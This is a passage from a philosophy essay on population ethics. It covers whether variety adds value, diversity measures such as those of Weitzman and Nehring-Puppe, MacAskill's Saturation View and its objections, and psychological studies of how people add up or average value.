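If variety is a weak value, it might never outweigh a whole life, in which case even someone who believes in it would save the eleven. But it would still break ties. Livermore imagines a medicine that can save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, homogeneous group. Variety is a reason to save the small group, but many people would think it fairer to toss a coin. Livermore considers justifying the preference as a kind of insurance against being unusual, but rejects this because people with rare experiences may be rich and powerful. He suggests that equal respect might outweigh variety here, but that variety could take priority if we were allocating a scarce fertility treatment, which affects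 who will be born.

Variety seems much more plausible as a reason to create some lives instead of others than as a reason to save one person instead of another. Someone who includes variety in a value function can say that the world is slightly better if the small group survives, but that it would be unfair to save that group by ignoring the other group's equal claim.

### Do duplicate experiences count twice?

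The claim that copies add less value is easy to confuse with the claim that there aren't really any copies. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view *Duplication* and the second *Unification*.

Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torturing someone would be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of their brain state existed elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere, and Unification would mean that nothing we did could create new pain or pleasure. Unification also implies that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has been in, and stop two minutes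 later.

Accepting Duplication doesn't settle whether variety is valuable, because two experiences can both exist without adding equal value to the world. Suppose one person has a life at 10, and we add another life at 10. The second life might add the following amounts:

| Second life | Unification, total view | Duplication, total view | Duplication, with a value for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 0 | 10 | 9.9 |
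| The same, but one background object is a different shade | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| A very different life | 10 | 10 | 10 |

As MacAskill explains, Unification implies that an exact copy of a life adds no value, but a copy with the slightest change of colour adds full value. The best future could therefore be an enormous number of lives that differ only in the shade of some background object. This would be almost as monotonous as Homogeneity, so Unification doesn't capture what people who value variety care about. They think a near-copy adds about as much as an exact copy, and that either still adds a good deal when there are only a few.

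Bostrom's argument about torture is still awkward for views that value variety if they treat good and bad experiences alike. He finds it implausible that torturing someone would be less bad because an exact copy of their pain exists elsewhere. It is hardly more plausible that the torture would be less bad because many other people have suffered similarly.

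## How can variety be built into a value function?

If near-copies of a good life add less value than new kinds of life, a value function needs a measure of how alike two lives are and a rule for turning likeness into value. Economists had already worked on this problem for endangered species. If we can't save them all, we might want to save the most diverse collection. Counting species isn't enough to find it, because two species of rhino are more alike than a rhino and a shark.

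### Distances and attributes

The economist Martin Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, calculates the diversity of a collection from the distance between each pair of its members. In a later paper on cranes, *What to Preserve?* (1993), Weitzman gives the rule as:

V(S) = the maximum, over every member i of S, of V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)

Here d is the distance from species i to its closest relative in the rest of the collection, and any species by itself has a fixed value. To value a collection, we remove one species, value the rest, and add d for the species we removed. If the result depends on which species we remove, we use the highest.

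Suppose whales, rhinos and sharks are each worth 10 alone. The distance between whales and rhinos is 6, and sharks are at a distance of 10 from both. Whales and rhinos together are worth 10 + 6 = 16, and adding sharks brings the total to 26. Adding whales last gives the same total, because rhinos and sharks together are worth 20 and whales add 6, their distance from rhinos.

*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) instead defines the diversity of a collection as the total value of all the attributes that at least one member has, counting each attribute once. Suppose being a mammal is worth 4, the features peculiar to whales and to rhinos are worth 6 each, and the features peculiar to sharks are worth 10. All three together are again worth 26. Whales and rhinos together are worth 16 rather than 20 because being a mammal counts only once.

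The two methods come apart when attributes cut across each other. The three species come from a survey chapter by Nehring and Puppe, *Diversity*, which also considers the attribute of living in the ocean, shared by whales and sharks. We can include it and still keep each species worth 10:

| Attribute | Value | Species that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | 4 | Whales, rhinos |
| Ocean-living | 3 | Whales, sharks |
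| Peculiar to whales | 3 | Whales |
| Peculiar to rhinos | 6 | Rhinos |
| Peculiar to sharks | 7 | Sharks |

The attributes add up to 23. If the distance between two species is the value of the attributes that one has and the other lacks, then whales are 6 from rhinos and 7 from sharks, and rhinos are 10 from sharks. Weitzman's rule now gives 26, because rhinos and sharks are worth 20 and whales are 6 from their closest relative. But rhinos are already mammals and sharks already live in the ocean, so whales add only the 3 that is unique to them. Weitzman's rule overcounts because it compares whales with one relative at a time. Nehring and Puppe show that adding the distance to the closest relative is correct exactly when the attributes form a hierarchy, as they do if only the branches of an evolutionary tree matter.

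The attribute method is more accurate but needs far more information. Ten species have 1,023 possible attributes, one for each group of species that could share something. That is as many values as we needed in an earlier section, when every combination of ten goods could have its own extra value. To make the method usable, Nehring and Puppe restrict which attributes can count. For instance, weighing between 3 and 5 kilograms might count, but weighing an odd number of grams wouldn't.

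Both methods make the value of one species depend on which others survive, so a ranking of collections isn't separable across species. Weitzman found that shifting protection from a more endangered crane to a safer one can therefore raise expected diversity. Africa's two crowned cranes are closely related to each other but very distant from all other cranes. Experts put the chance of extinction in the wild within fifty years at 19% for the black crowned crane and 6% for the grey. Moving one percentage point of survival probability from the black to the grey would raise expected diversity because it would cut the chance of losing both from 1.14% to 1%.

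### Adding diversity to wellbeing

Weitzman notes that we could add the direct benefits of a species, such as its beauty, to its contribution to diversity. Livermore proposes something similar for people, which he calls *heteric welfarism*. He treats diversity of experience as a component of value alongside total wellbeing and equality, and considers Weitzman's measure a promising way to calculate that diversity.

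Livermore leaves open how much each component should count. Suppose we take total wellbeing, subtract half the gap between the best-off and the worst-off, and add diversity. Suppose also that any two of the sculptor, the sailor and the mathematician are 3 apart, and that a single life has a diversity of 0. Then Variety scores 27 − 1 + 6 = 32, and Homogeneity, with three identical sculptors at 10, scores 30 − 0 + 0 = 30.

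Livermore describes a procedure that differs slightly from Weitzman's. It starts with any member of the collection and repeatedly adds the remaining member closest to those already included. This can make diversity fall when a new kind of life appears. Three lives that are each 10 apart have a diversity of 20, but adding a fourth life 6 away from each lowers the result to 18. Weitzman's rule never does this, because it always takes the maximum.

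We also have to decide whether to measure the diversity of lives or of experiences. Livermore imagines two worlds, each with three people who have three experiences each. In the first, everyone has X, then Y, then Z. In the second, one person has X, Y, Z, another has X, Y, Y, and the third has X, Z, Z. Each kind of experience occurs three times in both worlds, so their experiences are equally diverse, but the first world has no diversity of lives. Livermore prefers to measure lives, partly because it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins.

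Simply adding diversity to total wellbeing has two limitations. First, one example of each kind adds as much diversity as many, so a trillion sculptors with one sailor and one mathematician are as diverse as an even mixture of the three, though they seem almost as monotonous as Homogeneity. Second, total wellbeing still has no upper limit, so the Repugnant Conclusion still follows. Livermore doubts that this conclusion is so repugnant when the lives are varied, and also suggests that perhaps no increase in population could make up for diversity below some minimum.

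### The Saturation View

MacAskill's proposal in Forethought's draft, which he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, combines variety and wellbeing in a different way. The *Saturation View* values experiences by their place on a map of possible experiences. Each point on the map is a *type*, or qualitative kind of experience, and similar types are close together. How good an experience is for the person having it isn't part of its type. MacAskill compares the map to a colour wheel lit by tiny lamps. We calculate the value of a world in four steps:

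1. Each good experience adds *intensity*, in proportion to its wellbeing, to its own place on the map and to places nearby.
2. For each place, we add up the intensity from all the experiences that reach it.
3. A function φ turns intensity into brightness. More intensity always means more brightness, but the increases get smaller and smaller, and brightness can't exceed 1.
4. We do the same for bad experiences on a separate copy of the map, then subtract their total brightness from that of the good experiences.

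If the map has n regions, with good intensities I and bad intensities J, this gives:

V = φ(I₁) + … + φ(Iₙ) − φ(J₁) − … − φ(Jₙ)

The full theory uses a continuous map, so the sums become integrals, and it lets some regions count for more than others.

MacAskill illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid. The eight coloured outer cells stand for types of life with wellbeing of at least 0.01, or at most −0.01. The central cell stands for lives with wellbeing closer to zero. A life of an outer type spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, even at a corner, so a corner type covers four cells and a type in the middle of a side covers six. A life of the central type contributes its wellbeing only to its own cell. The function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

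An example population has two red lives at 3 and 5, a purple life at 6, and a turquoise life at −4. Red is in a corner, so its 8 units are spread over four cells, 2 on each. Purple is beside it, in the middle of a side, so its 6 units are spread over six cells, 1 on each, including all four of red's.

| Cells | From red | From purple | Intensity | Brightness of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reached by both | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
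| Two reached by purple only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The other three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The good lives have a value of 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. Turquoise is in another corner, so it puts 1 unit of bad intensity on each of four cells, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2. The world's value is therefore 2.

However many purple lives we create, they reach only six cells, and each cell stays below 1. A world with one type of life therefore has a value below 6, while a world with all the types can get as close as we like to 9. A varied world can have more value even when it has few people. Eight purple lives at 10 have a value of about 5.6, while eight lives at 9, one of each outer type, have about 7.9.

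The Saturation View still adds up value, but its components are regions of possible experience instead of lives. A life's contribution depends on how bright its region already is. This is much like adding up attributes. Nehring and Puppe suggest a version that applies a function with diminishing returns to the share of the population that has each attribute, then adds up the results. MacAskill applies his function to an amount of wellbeing instead. Adding another sculptor can reduce diversity in Nehring and Puppe's version, because it lowers every other group's share, but it doesn't reduce the brightness of any region in MacAskill's.

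### How the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion

In the nine-cell version, lives between 0 and 0.01 light only the central cell, so their total value stays below 1 however many there are. A single purple life at 10 has a value of 3.75, so it is better than any number of lives barely worth living.

MacAskill can also accept restricted versions of both steps in Parfit's argument from A to A+ to B. As long as every existing person keeps the same type of life, improving everyone's life and adding more good lives doesn't make a world worse. If all the types stay the same, a world gets better when average wellbeing rises and people become more equal. But these steps can't lead to a world where all lives are barely worth living, because many of the original types of life don't exist at such a low level of wellbeing.

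Even with a ceiling on value, for any actual population of wonderful lives, some enormous population of barely good lives could still be better. Any actual population of wonderful lives falls short of 9, and if barely good lives could be as varied as wonderful ones, enough of them would bring every cell close to 1 and the total closer to 9. MacAskill therefore needs a further assumption, *low-welfare confinement*: the highest value that worlds of barely good lives can approach is lower than the highest that worlds of better lives can approach.

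One of MacAskill's two defences of this assumption is that the map represents only "variety worth having", so our judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant can help us draw it. This defence gives someone who doubts that the conclusion is repugnant no new reason to reject it. Cosmos Institute objects to building the map from the moral intuitions of the people drawing it, a method that a later section examines.

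The other defence is that barely good experiences really are less varied. MacAskill points out that the barely positive levels of wellbeing cover a tiny range compared with the higher ones. But since wellbeing isn't part of an experience's type, a narrow range of wellbeing needn't mean a narrow range of types. His examples are more convincing. A bike ride can be barely enjoyable, but he thinks creative insight and appreciation of the sublime can't be. This is plausible for experiences of ordinary length, though a flash of insight lasting a hundredth of a second might not be worth much.

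Even if we grant the assumption, the nine-cell version avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only for lives below its threshold. Lives at exactly 0.01 can be of all eight outer types, so enough of them can approach 9 and surpass any given population of wonderful lives. Critical-level views have the same problem with lives just above the critical level. A smoother version could let experiences light a wider area of the map as they get better, which would remove the sudden jump at 0.01. Only lives a good deal better than 0.01 could then surpass the wonderful ones in large enough numbers, and how much better would depend on how we drew the map.

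Low-welfare confinement also works less well for whole lives than for experiences. In what Parfit called *rollercoaster lives*, great joys and terrible suffering almost cancel out. Such lives are barely worth living but can be extremely varied. MacAskill could insist that this isn't the kind of variety that matters. He leans towards applying the view to experiences. He accepts that enough rollercoaster lives could then be better than a population of wonderful lives, and he doesn't find this repugnant.

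### A ceiling on gambles

The ceiling prevents fanaticism more directly. In the nine-cell version, every outcome is worth less than 9, so a gamble with a probability p of some wonderful outcome and nothing otherwise has an expected value below 9p. A guaranteed outcome worth 4 is therefore better than any such gamble if the chance of winning is less than four in nine.

Valuing variety helps answer a step-by-step argument for fanaticism. Suppose you can have a very good outcome for certain, or a 99.9% chance of ten times as much wellbeing and a 0.1% chance of nothing. The risk seems worth taking. But if you accept 50,000 such trades, your chance of getting anything falls to about one in five billion trillion. MacAskill thinks we should stop trading once the extra wellbeing could come only from adding near-copies of experiences that are already abundant. That stopping point is less arbitrary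 than picking a probability and ignoring everything below it.

However, a preference for variety doesn't by itself justify a ceiling. If φ(x) were log(1 + x), each extra copy would add less value, but enough copies could still outweigh anything, and fanaticism would return. To justify a ceiling, we need the stronger judgement that some varied and excellent world is better than *any* number of copies of one excellent life. MacAskill makes this judgement, but someone could prefer Variety to Homogeneity without making it, because the two have the same population.

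This ceiling, like one on total wellbeing, conflicts with Harsanyi's requirement about prospects that are better for everyone. MacAskill can make such conflicts negligible in ordinary cases by having φ rise almost in a straight line until there are a great many similar experiences. He calls this *soft saturation*.

### Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens

Parfit's point about ancient Egypt also applies to the Saturation View, because it makes the value of a life depend on how many similar lives there are, including distant and past ones. Philosophers call this the *Egyptology objection*. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) credits Jeff McMahan with first raising it against the average view.

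Tarsney and colleagues discuss Kalle Grill's proposal to average the wellbeing of each generation and add up the averages. This makes the ancient Egyptians irrelevant to parents today, but not to parents in ancient Mesoamerica, who could not have had any contact with them. It would also make aliens in distant galaxies relevant if they were born around the same time as us. Tarsney and colleagues find these results as implausible as the original one. They allow that some dependence on other lives is reasonable, for example if a child would be much worse off than the rest of their community.

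MacAskill accepts that the Saturation View also makes the value of our lives depend on distant lives, but says the dependence is much milder. Each type of life affects only a tiny part of the map of possible lives, so Egyptians and aliens make no difference to the value of our lives unless they are very like us. With soft saturation, even very similar lives make almost no difference unless there are vast numbers of them. One of his suggested functions is φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k). If k is 10, this function differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 even halfway to the ceiling. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would be natural to consider this before creating another.

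This is a good reply to the standard example, but soft saturation weakens the view's support for variety. If trillions of copies hardly reduce the value of the next one, fifteen identical colonies are worth nearly fifteen times as much as one. The Saturation View would then favour Livermore's Identical Plan, with fifteen ships, over the Unique Plan, with ten. People who prefer the Unique Plan need copies to lose value much sooner, which makes distant lives matter more. If the universe is very large, we may never know how many aliens have experiences like ours, so we may never know how much good we do by creating another happy life.

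Tarsney and colleagues also objected that Grill's proposal can count a change as an improvement even though the same people exist and every one of them is worse off. They considered this objection decisive. The Saturation View has the same implication. Suppose the eight people with purple lives at 10 instead had eight different types of life at 9. Each would be worse off, but the value of the world would rise from 5.6 to 7.9. MacAskill could repeat his reply to Thornley about art and nature. The view does satisfy Pareto when everyone's type of life stays the same.

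### When suffering becomes cheap

By default, the Saturation View treats bad experiences like good ones, so each additional one also counts for less. In the nine-cell example, the first turquoise life at −4 lowered the value of the world by 2. If turquoise lives already add up to −400, another life at −4 lowers that value by only about 0.0004. A barely good life at 0.009 raises it by about 0.009 if there are no other good lives lighting the central cell. So creating both lives would make the world better, although the suffering in the bad life is hundreds of times greater than the happiness in the good one.

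MacAskill calls this the *cheap suffering* problem and considers it part of the strongest argument against his view. His main reply is that any theory that limits how bad the world can get and ranks options by expected value has an implication just as bad. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering. You can either do nothing or do something that will create one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, the trillion lives make so little difference that the second option has the higher expected value.

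The reply seems correct, but it shows only that MacAskill's rivals share the problem if they put a floor under value. If we dropped the floor and counted bad experiences in a plain sum, while keeping the ceiling on good ones, a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh any amount of good. A guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with an absurdly small risk of creating a vast number of lives that are only just bad. MacAskill finds this unacceptable, and suggests making the floor astronomically low, so that extra suffering counts for little only in extraordinary circumstances.

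The problem gets worse if the components are experiences instead of lives. In a huge population, everyone might have many different joys but far more suffering, always of the same kind. In the nine-cell version, the joys could approach a value of 9. If the suffering is all of one corner type, it can subtract at most 4. This world would have a value of about 5, although every life in it was worse than no life at all. Rollercoaster lives are harder to defend because the same reasoning also supports these lives.

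The symmetry also makes a uniform hell better than a varied one in which everyone suffers less. If eight people all suffer purple-type torture at −10, the value is about −5.6. If they suffer eight different tortures at −8, the value is about −7.8. MacAskill supports his intuition that varied torture is worse by noting that religious and literary hells usually contain many torments. He admits that this is partly because punishments are meant to fit different sins, and that Sisyphus's punishment seems terrible because it is always the same.

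MacAskill suggests in his replies to comments that the map could have many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience, so that only variety among good experiences adds value. But if value still has a floor, torture would matter less when there was already enough suffering of *any* kind, not just similar suffering. Livermore avoids this by giving no weight to the variety of suffering and counting a bad experience just as much however common it is. He doesn't put a floor under value, though, so he would have to deal with tiny chances of vast suffering, which MacAskill's floor keeps from dominating decisions.

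### Does variety justify inequality?

One reader worried that if a billion people all have fairly good lives of the same kind, the Saturation View implies that any extra resources should go to one person, to create the first wealthy tycoon. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but only if the tycoon's life becomes different in kind. Being better off isn't enough, since wellbeing isn't part of a life's type. He adds that if variety stays the same, inequality is never good on this view, and that giving more weight to the wellbeing of worse-off people would make it bad.

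The second part of this reply fails if better lives light a wider area, as the formal version of the view allows. Suppose a life with wellbeing below 10 lights only its own region, while a life at 10 or above divides its wellbeing equally between its own region and a neighbouring one. Two lives of the same type at 9 have a value of φ(18), or about 0.95. If one is at 8 and the other at 10, the value is φ(13) + φ(5), or about 1.76. The unequal world is better, even though the types and the total wellbeing are the same. MacAskill could fix the area that each type lights, but he would then lose one way to keep barely good lives from lighting the whole map.

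If the components are whole lives, the view also favours helping people with unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people are worse off and would benefit more. This is a major reason MacAskill prefers to use experiences as the components. A person with an unusual life may have mostly ordinary experiences, so the bias is probably smaller. But an unusual pleasure can still count for more than an equal pleasure that many people have had.

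### A universe that is already full

Infinite populations are a problem for the total view. If there are already infinitely many good lives, the total stays infinite whether we end world hunger or cause a famine. On the Saturation View, even an infinite world has a value between the floor and the ceiling. If there are infinitely many purple lives, adding a few lives of a very different type still makes the world better.

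But a commenter on MacAskill's replies points out that an infinite and sufficiently varied universe would already contain every type of experience infinitely many times. Every region would be as bright as possible, so nothing we did could make the world better. In his draft, MacAskill offers two responses. We could accept that such a universe can't be improved, or measure intensity with *hyperreal* numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. If a region's intensity is an infinite number H, its brightness is 1 − 1/(H + 1), and one more good life raises its brightness by an infinitely small amount. MacAskill leans towards using hyperreals, although some comparisons between infinite worlds would then have no definite answer.

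It restores a reason to end world hunger, but an infinitely small one. If there is any ordinary chance, say one in a thousand, that the regions we can affect aren't already full, the good we could do in that case outweighs everything we could do in a full universe. We would have to decide everything as if the universe weren't full, except when breaking ties. In practice this might lead to sensible choices. But if the universe is full, the view still implies that preventing a famine makes the world better by less than any positive fraction, because of people in other galaxies who will never know about it.

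## Do people's own moral judgements add value up?

Arguments about variety, fairness and population size all appeal to judgements about examples, usually those of philosophers, who know which theory each example supports. Psychologists have put similar questions to larger groups of people and found that they often don't add up value when they answer. Pluralists can take this as evidence that people value things a sum leaves out. Utilitarians can reply that people are bad at adding, so their answers aren't evidence about what is valuable.

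### Adding or averaging?

In the 1960s the psychologist Norman Anderson tested whether people add or average what they learn about a stranger. Suppose some people read two very favourable facts about a stranger, each worth 9 on a ten-point scale, and others also read a mildly favourable fact worth 6. The extra fact should improve their impression if they add, because the sum rises from 18 to 24, but worsen it if they average, because the average falls from 9 to 8. Anderson found that mildly favourable information slightly lowered people's opinion of a very likeable stranger, and mildly unfavourable information slightly raised their opinion of a very unlikeable one.

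People don't take a plain average either, since four very favourable facts impress them more than two. Anderson explained this by supposing that people start from a neutral impression and include it in the average. If the neutral impression is 5, two facts rated 9 give (5 + 9 + 9)/3, or about 7.7, and four give 8.2. Two facts rated 9 and two rated 6 give only 7.

An average may be the right answer to Anderson's question, since a person doesn't become more likeable just because we know more about them. People also seem able to change the rule when the question changes. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, participants compared two sets of incomes, one with the higher sum and the other with the higher average. When all the incomes in a set belonged to one person or one family, participants gave the higher economic status to the set with the higher sum. When the same incomes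 belonged to different members of a group, they gave it to the set with the higher average. Both answers are sensible, because a family can pool its income.

Averaging is harder to justify for wrongdoing. In *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), 81 students rated single acts on a scale where lower numbers are worse. Keeping a dime found in a phone booth scored 8.79, pocketing a waitress's tip 4.85, and poisoning a neighbour's barking dog 1.95. Other students, 100 in one experiment and 38 in another, rated how wrong it would be to do two such acts. If people add or average with fixed weights, replacing one act with a worse one should lower the rating by the same amount whatever the other act is. The ratings of 85 of the 100 students didn't follow this rule. The replacement lowered the rating less when the other act was already very bad, and the worse act pulled the rating of the pair towards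 its own.

Birnbaum tested whether the students were just running out of room at the bottom of the scale by leaving out the two worst acts, adding labels for more serious wrongs, and stretching the scale. The pattern remained each time. But the stretching relied on the assumption that people average when two acts are about equally bad, so it didn't cover every possible scale. To rule out every sum, we would need a reversal like the one about the farm and the apartment, and here the effect only shrank. The fixed-weight rule also predicted the ratings closely, with correlations of about 0.94 and 0.95. This supports Winterfeldt and Fischer's point that a sum can be a good approximation even when it is the wrong formula.

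### Lives that go on too long

Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, applied something like Anderson's test to whole lives. In three studies, people rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They also rated a terrible life as better with some moderately bad years added. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi called these the James Dean Effect and the Alexander Solzhenitsyn Effect, respectively.

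Daniel Kahneman describes one of the experiments in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). A woman called Jen is extremely happy until she dies instantly in an accident. People thought her life was equally desirable whether it lasted 30 years or 60, but they thought it was worse if it included five extra years that were pleasant but less happy. This held even when the same people judged both versions, one straight after the other, which Kahneman had not expected.

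Philosophers who care about the order of good and bad times can accept some of this. Perhaps Jen's life was better because it never declined. But people also gave lower ratings of Jen's *total happiness* when her life included the five extra pleasant years. Pleasant years can't reduce a total, even if they make the life as a whole worse. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* found a similar confusion, with events after a person's death changing ratings of how happy the person had been. If someone's life's work succeeds after they die, their life may have had more meaning, but they can't have been any happier. People seem to form an overall verdict on a life and then use it to answer whatever question they are asked. The verdict may reflect a real concern with how lives end, but we can't treat it as a careful judgement about the value of extra years.

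Bad events can have the same effect. *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events* (Seta, Haire and Seta, 2008) reports three experiments in which people reacted more negatively to one very bad event than to the same event together with a mildly bad one. When they could choose, they chose the situation with both events. This choice is hard to justify by any value, unless the smaller misfortune somehow makes the larger one easier to bear.

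### Birds, refugees and civilisations

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. Taken literally, these offers imply that the first 2,000 birds are worth 4 cents each and the other 198,000 are each worth about a thousandth of that.

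Even if value has diminishing returns, it would be surprising if they set in so early. A better explanation is that people pictured an oil-soaked bird, felt bad, and offered what they usually give to a good cause. The survey also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so people may have responded to the proportion. Paul Slovic and colleagues found a similar effect with human lives. People thought it more valuable to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than the same number in a camp of 250,000.

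The most detailed evidence on how people judge populations comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 people. Some of their answers are consistent with adding up value. People thought it good to create a happy person and bad to create an unhappy one. They also thought a population needed about 1.5 to 3 times as many happy people as unhappy ones to be good overall, and a sum can match this by giving suffering more weight.

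Other answers look more like averaging. In one experiment, 369 people rated the effect of adding one person to a world, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (no difference) to 7 (much better). Adding a happy person scored 5.64 if the world was empty and 4.74 if it already held 10 billion people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On the total view, the two additions are equally good. But the result may only show how people use words like "much better", since we normally judge the size of a change against what was there before. Someone can call ten dollars a big addition to an empty wallet and a small one to a full bank account, and still think the ten dollars are worth the same in both cases.

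In another experiment, 213 people chose between a civilisation of 1,000 people at the maximum happiness of 100 and a larger but less happy one. Some had to answer quickly from the gut, while others had to think "long and hard". In the table, numbers above 4 indicate a preference for the larger civilisation.

| Larger civilisation | Quick answers | Reflective answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
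| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

These people cared about both the average and the total. They were willing to give up a little average happiness for a hundred times as many people. But once the average had fallen to 50, multiplying the population by 10,000 hardly changed their answers. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may require a minimum average level, and that adding more people can't make up for falling below it. Critical-level views also have a threshold, but it applies to each life, and enough lives above it can still outweigh anything.

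The same people may simply have misunderstood the numbers. In a related experiment with 825 people, about half compared 4,000 people at 60 with 6,000 at 40, so both totals were 240,000. The rest compared the same numbers of people at −60 and −40. Both groups tended to prefer the population with the better average, but only 47% realised the totals were equal. About a third gave the level of a single person as the total. However, the preference was just as clear among those who got the arithmetic right, so confusion can't be the whole explanation.

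The answers about suffering are the hardest to defend. Caviola and colleagues asked 245 people to compare two populations. One had 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, and the other had those same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. People tended to prefer the larger population, presumably because its average is slightly higher, even though it contains nearly twice as much suffering and nobody in it is better off.

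### Equal access or more lives

A concern for fairness, rather than poor arithmetic, can lead people to prefer a policy that helps everyone over one that saves more lives. Peter Ubel and colleagues (1996) described a health service that could afford either a cheap cancer screening test for everyone, which would prevent 1,000 deaths, or a better test for a random half of the population, which would prevent 1,100. Of 568 prospective jurors, 56% chose the cheap test for everyone, as did 53% of 74 medical ethicists and 41% of 73 experts in medical decision making.

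The question gave both totals, so respondents didn't have to multiply anything. Two in five of the decision-making experts still preferred equal access, though they presumably understood that it would save 1,000 lives rather than 1,100. They seem to have valued something other than the number of lives.

It isn't obvious that choosing the cheap test for everyone is right. Before anyone knows who will get the better test, giving it to a random half offers each person a slightly higher chance of survival, so Harsanyi's third premise favours that option. Everyone also has a fair chance of getting the better test. Those who choose the cheap test must think that a fair chance isn't a good enough substitute for being included, or that efficiency isn't worth an extra hundred deaths. The second reason makes little sense, because the efficient option leads to fewer deaths. Some jurors may have been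 drawn to the word "everyone" without thinking about who would die.

### Refused trade-offs

Michael Gill and Shaun Nichols (2008) argue in *Sentimentalist Pluralism* that ordinary moral judgement rests on several independent rules, backed by different emotions, and that no master principle ranks them. But evidence of separate rules doesn't show how people weigh them. *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* points out that research on conflicts between values such as loyalty and fairness has typically compared people's questionnaire scores, or set one value against money, without making people choose between two moral values.

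People sometimes refuse to make a trade-off, or condemn others for considering one. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), a hospital administrator has to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a young boy's life or on other hospital needs. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he eventually saved the boy. But when he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock calls the first kind of choice a *taboo* trade-off and the second a *tragic* one.

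These reactions fit Raz's view that refusing to put a price on some things is part of valuing them properly, but they don't show that lives and money are incomparable. People who condemned the administrator for hesitating presumably thought the boy's life was clearly worth more than the money, which is a comparison. And a million dollars spent on other hospital needs could save other lives. Describing the choice that way makes it a tragic trade-off, although the hospital's options haven't changed.

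When lives are at stake on both sides, most people are willing to compromise. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it is certain to win. In one version, 6 million conscripted soldiers will die if the fighting stays conventional. The country could end the war sooner by bombing civilians who never supported it. About six fewer soldiers would die for every four civilians killed, so killing 4 million civilians would save all the soldiers.

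Each participant judged 21 versions of the scenario with different numbers, and then judged them all again with one detail changed, such as the soldiers being volunteers. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill civilians should choose no bombing, and someone who only wants to minimise deaths should choose the maximum. But 71% of participants chose something in between in at least some versions.

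This let Guzmán and colleagues check whether the compromises were consistent. Suppose you choose option X when Y, or something better than Y in both respects, was available. If you later choose Y when X, or something better than X, was available, you have contradicted yourself. Someone choosing at random would typically do this 61 times across the 21 versions. When neither the civilians nor the soldiers were willing participants, 71% of all people and 59% of those who compromised never contradicted themselves.

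The average answers closely fit a formula. With its parameters rounded, and with c and s for the millions of civilians spared and soldiers saved, it is:

v = 0.78√c + 0.62√s

For the version above, this gives:

| Civilians spared | Soldiers saved | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0 | 1.56 |
| 3 million | 1 million | 1.97 |
| 2 million | 3 million | 2.18 |
| 1 million | 4 million | 2.02 |
| 0 | 6 million | 1.52 |

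The formula is a sum with diminishing returns, so these people were adding across two kinds of value, not across people. Sparing the first million civilians is worth 0.78, while sparing the fourth million is worth only 0.21, though each of those civilians presumably has as much to lose. If every civilian's life counted equally and so did every soldier's, the best option would always be at one of the extremes, unless all the options tied. The answers fit a pluralist's weighted sum better than they fit the total view.

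The consistency is weaker evidence of adding up value than it looks. With only two components, it doesn't take much for a ranking to be a sum, and consistent choices don't establish even that. An inflexible rule could also produce consistent compromises, although Guzmán and colleagues say that none could. If you always spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers, your choices would always maximise the number of civilians spared times the number of soldiers saved (c × s). Apart from rounding, you would never contradict yourself, even though you hadn't weighed anything. This rule can't explain all the answers, because people on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. They also gave civilians less weight if the civilians had supported the war, and more if the soldiers had volunteered.

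The experiment started a dispute with the psychologist Joshua Greene, who had suggested that the thought of harming innocent people sets off an emotional alarm that we can't weigh against other considerations. Greene replied that his theory doesn't rule out compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) say that the theory still can't explain why the compromises are so consistent. Whichever side is right about the mechanism, the results are evidence that people are willing to trade these two values off against each other.

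### Values or mistakes?

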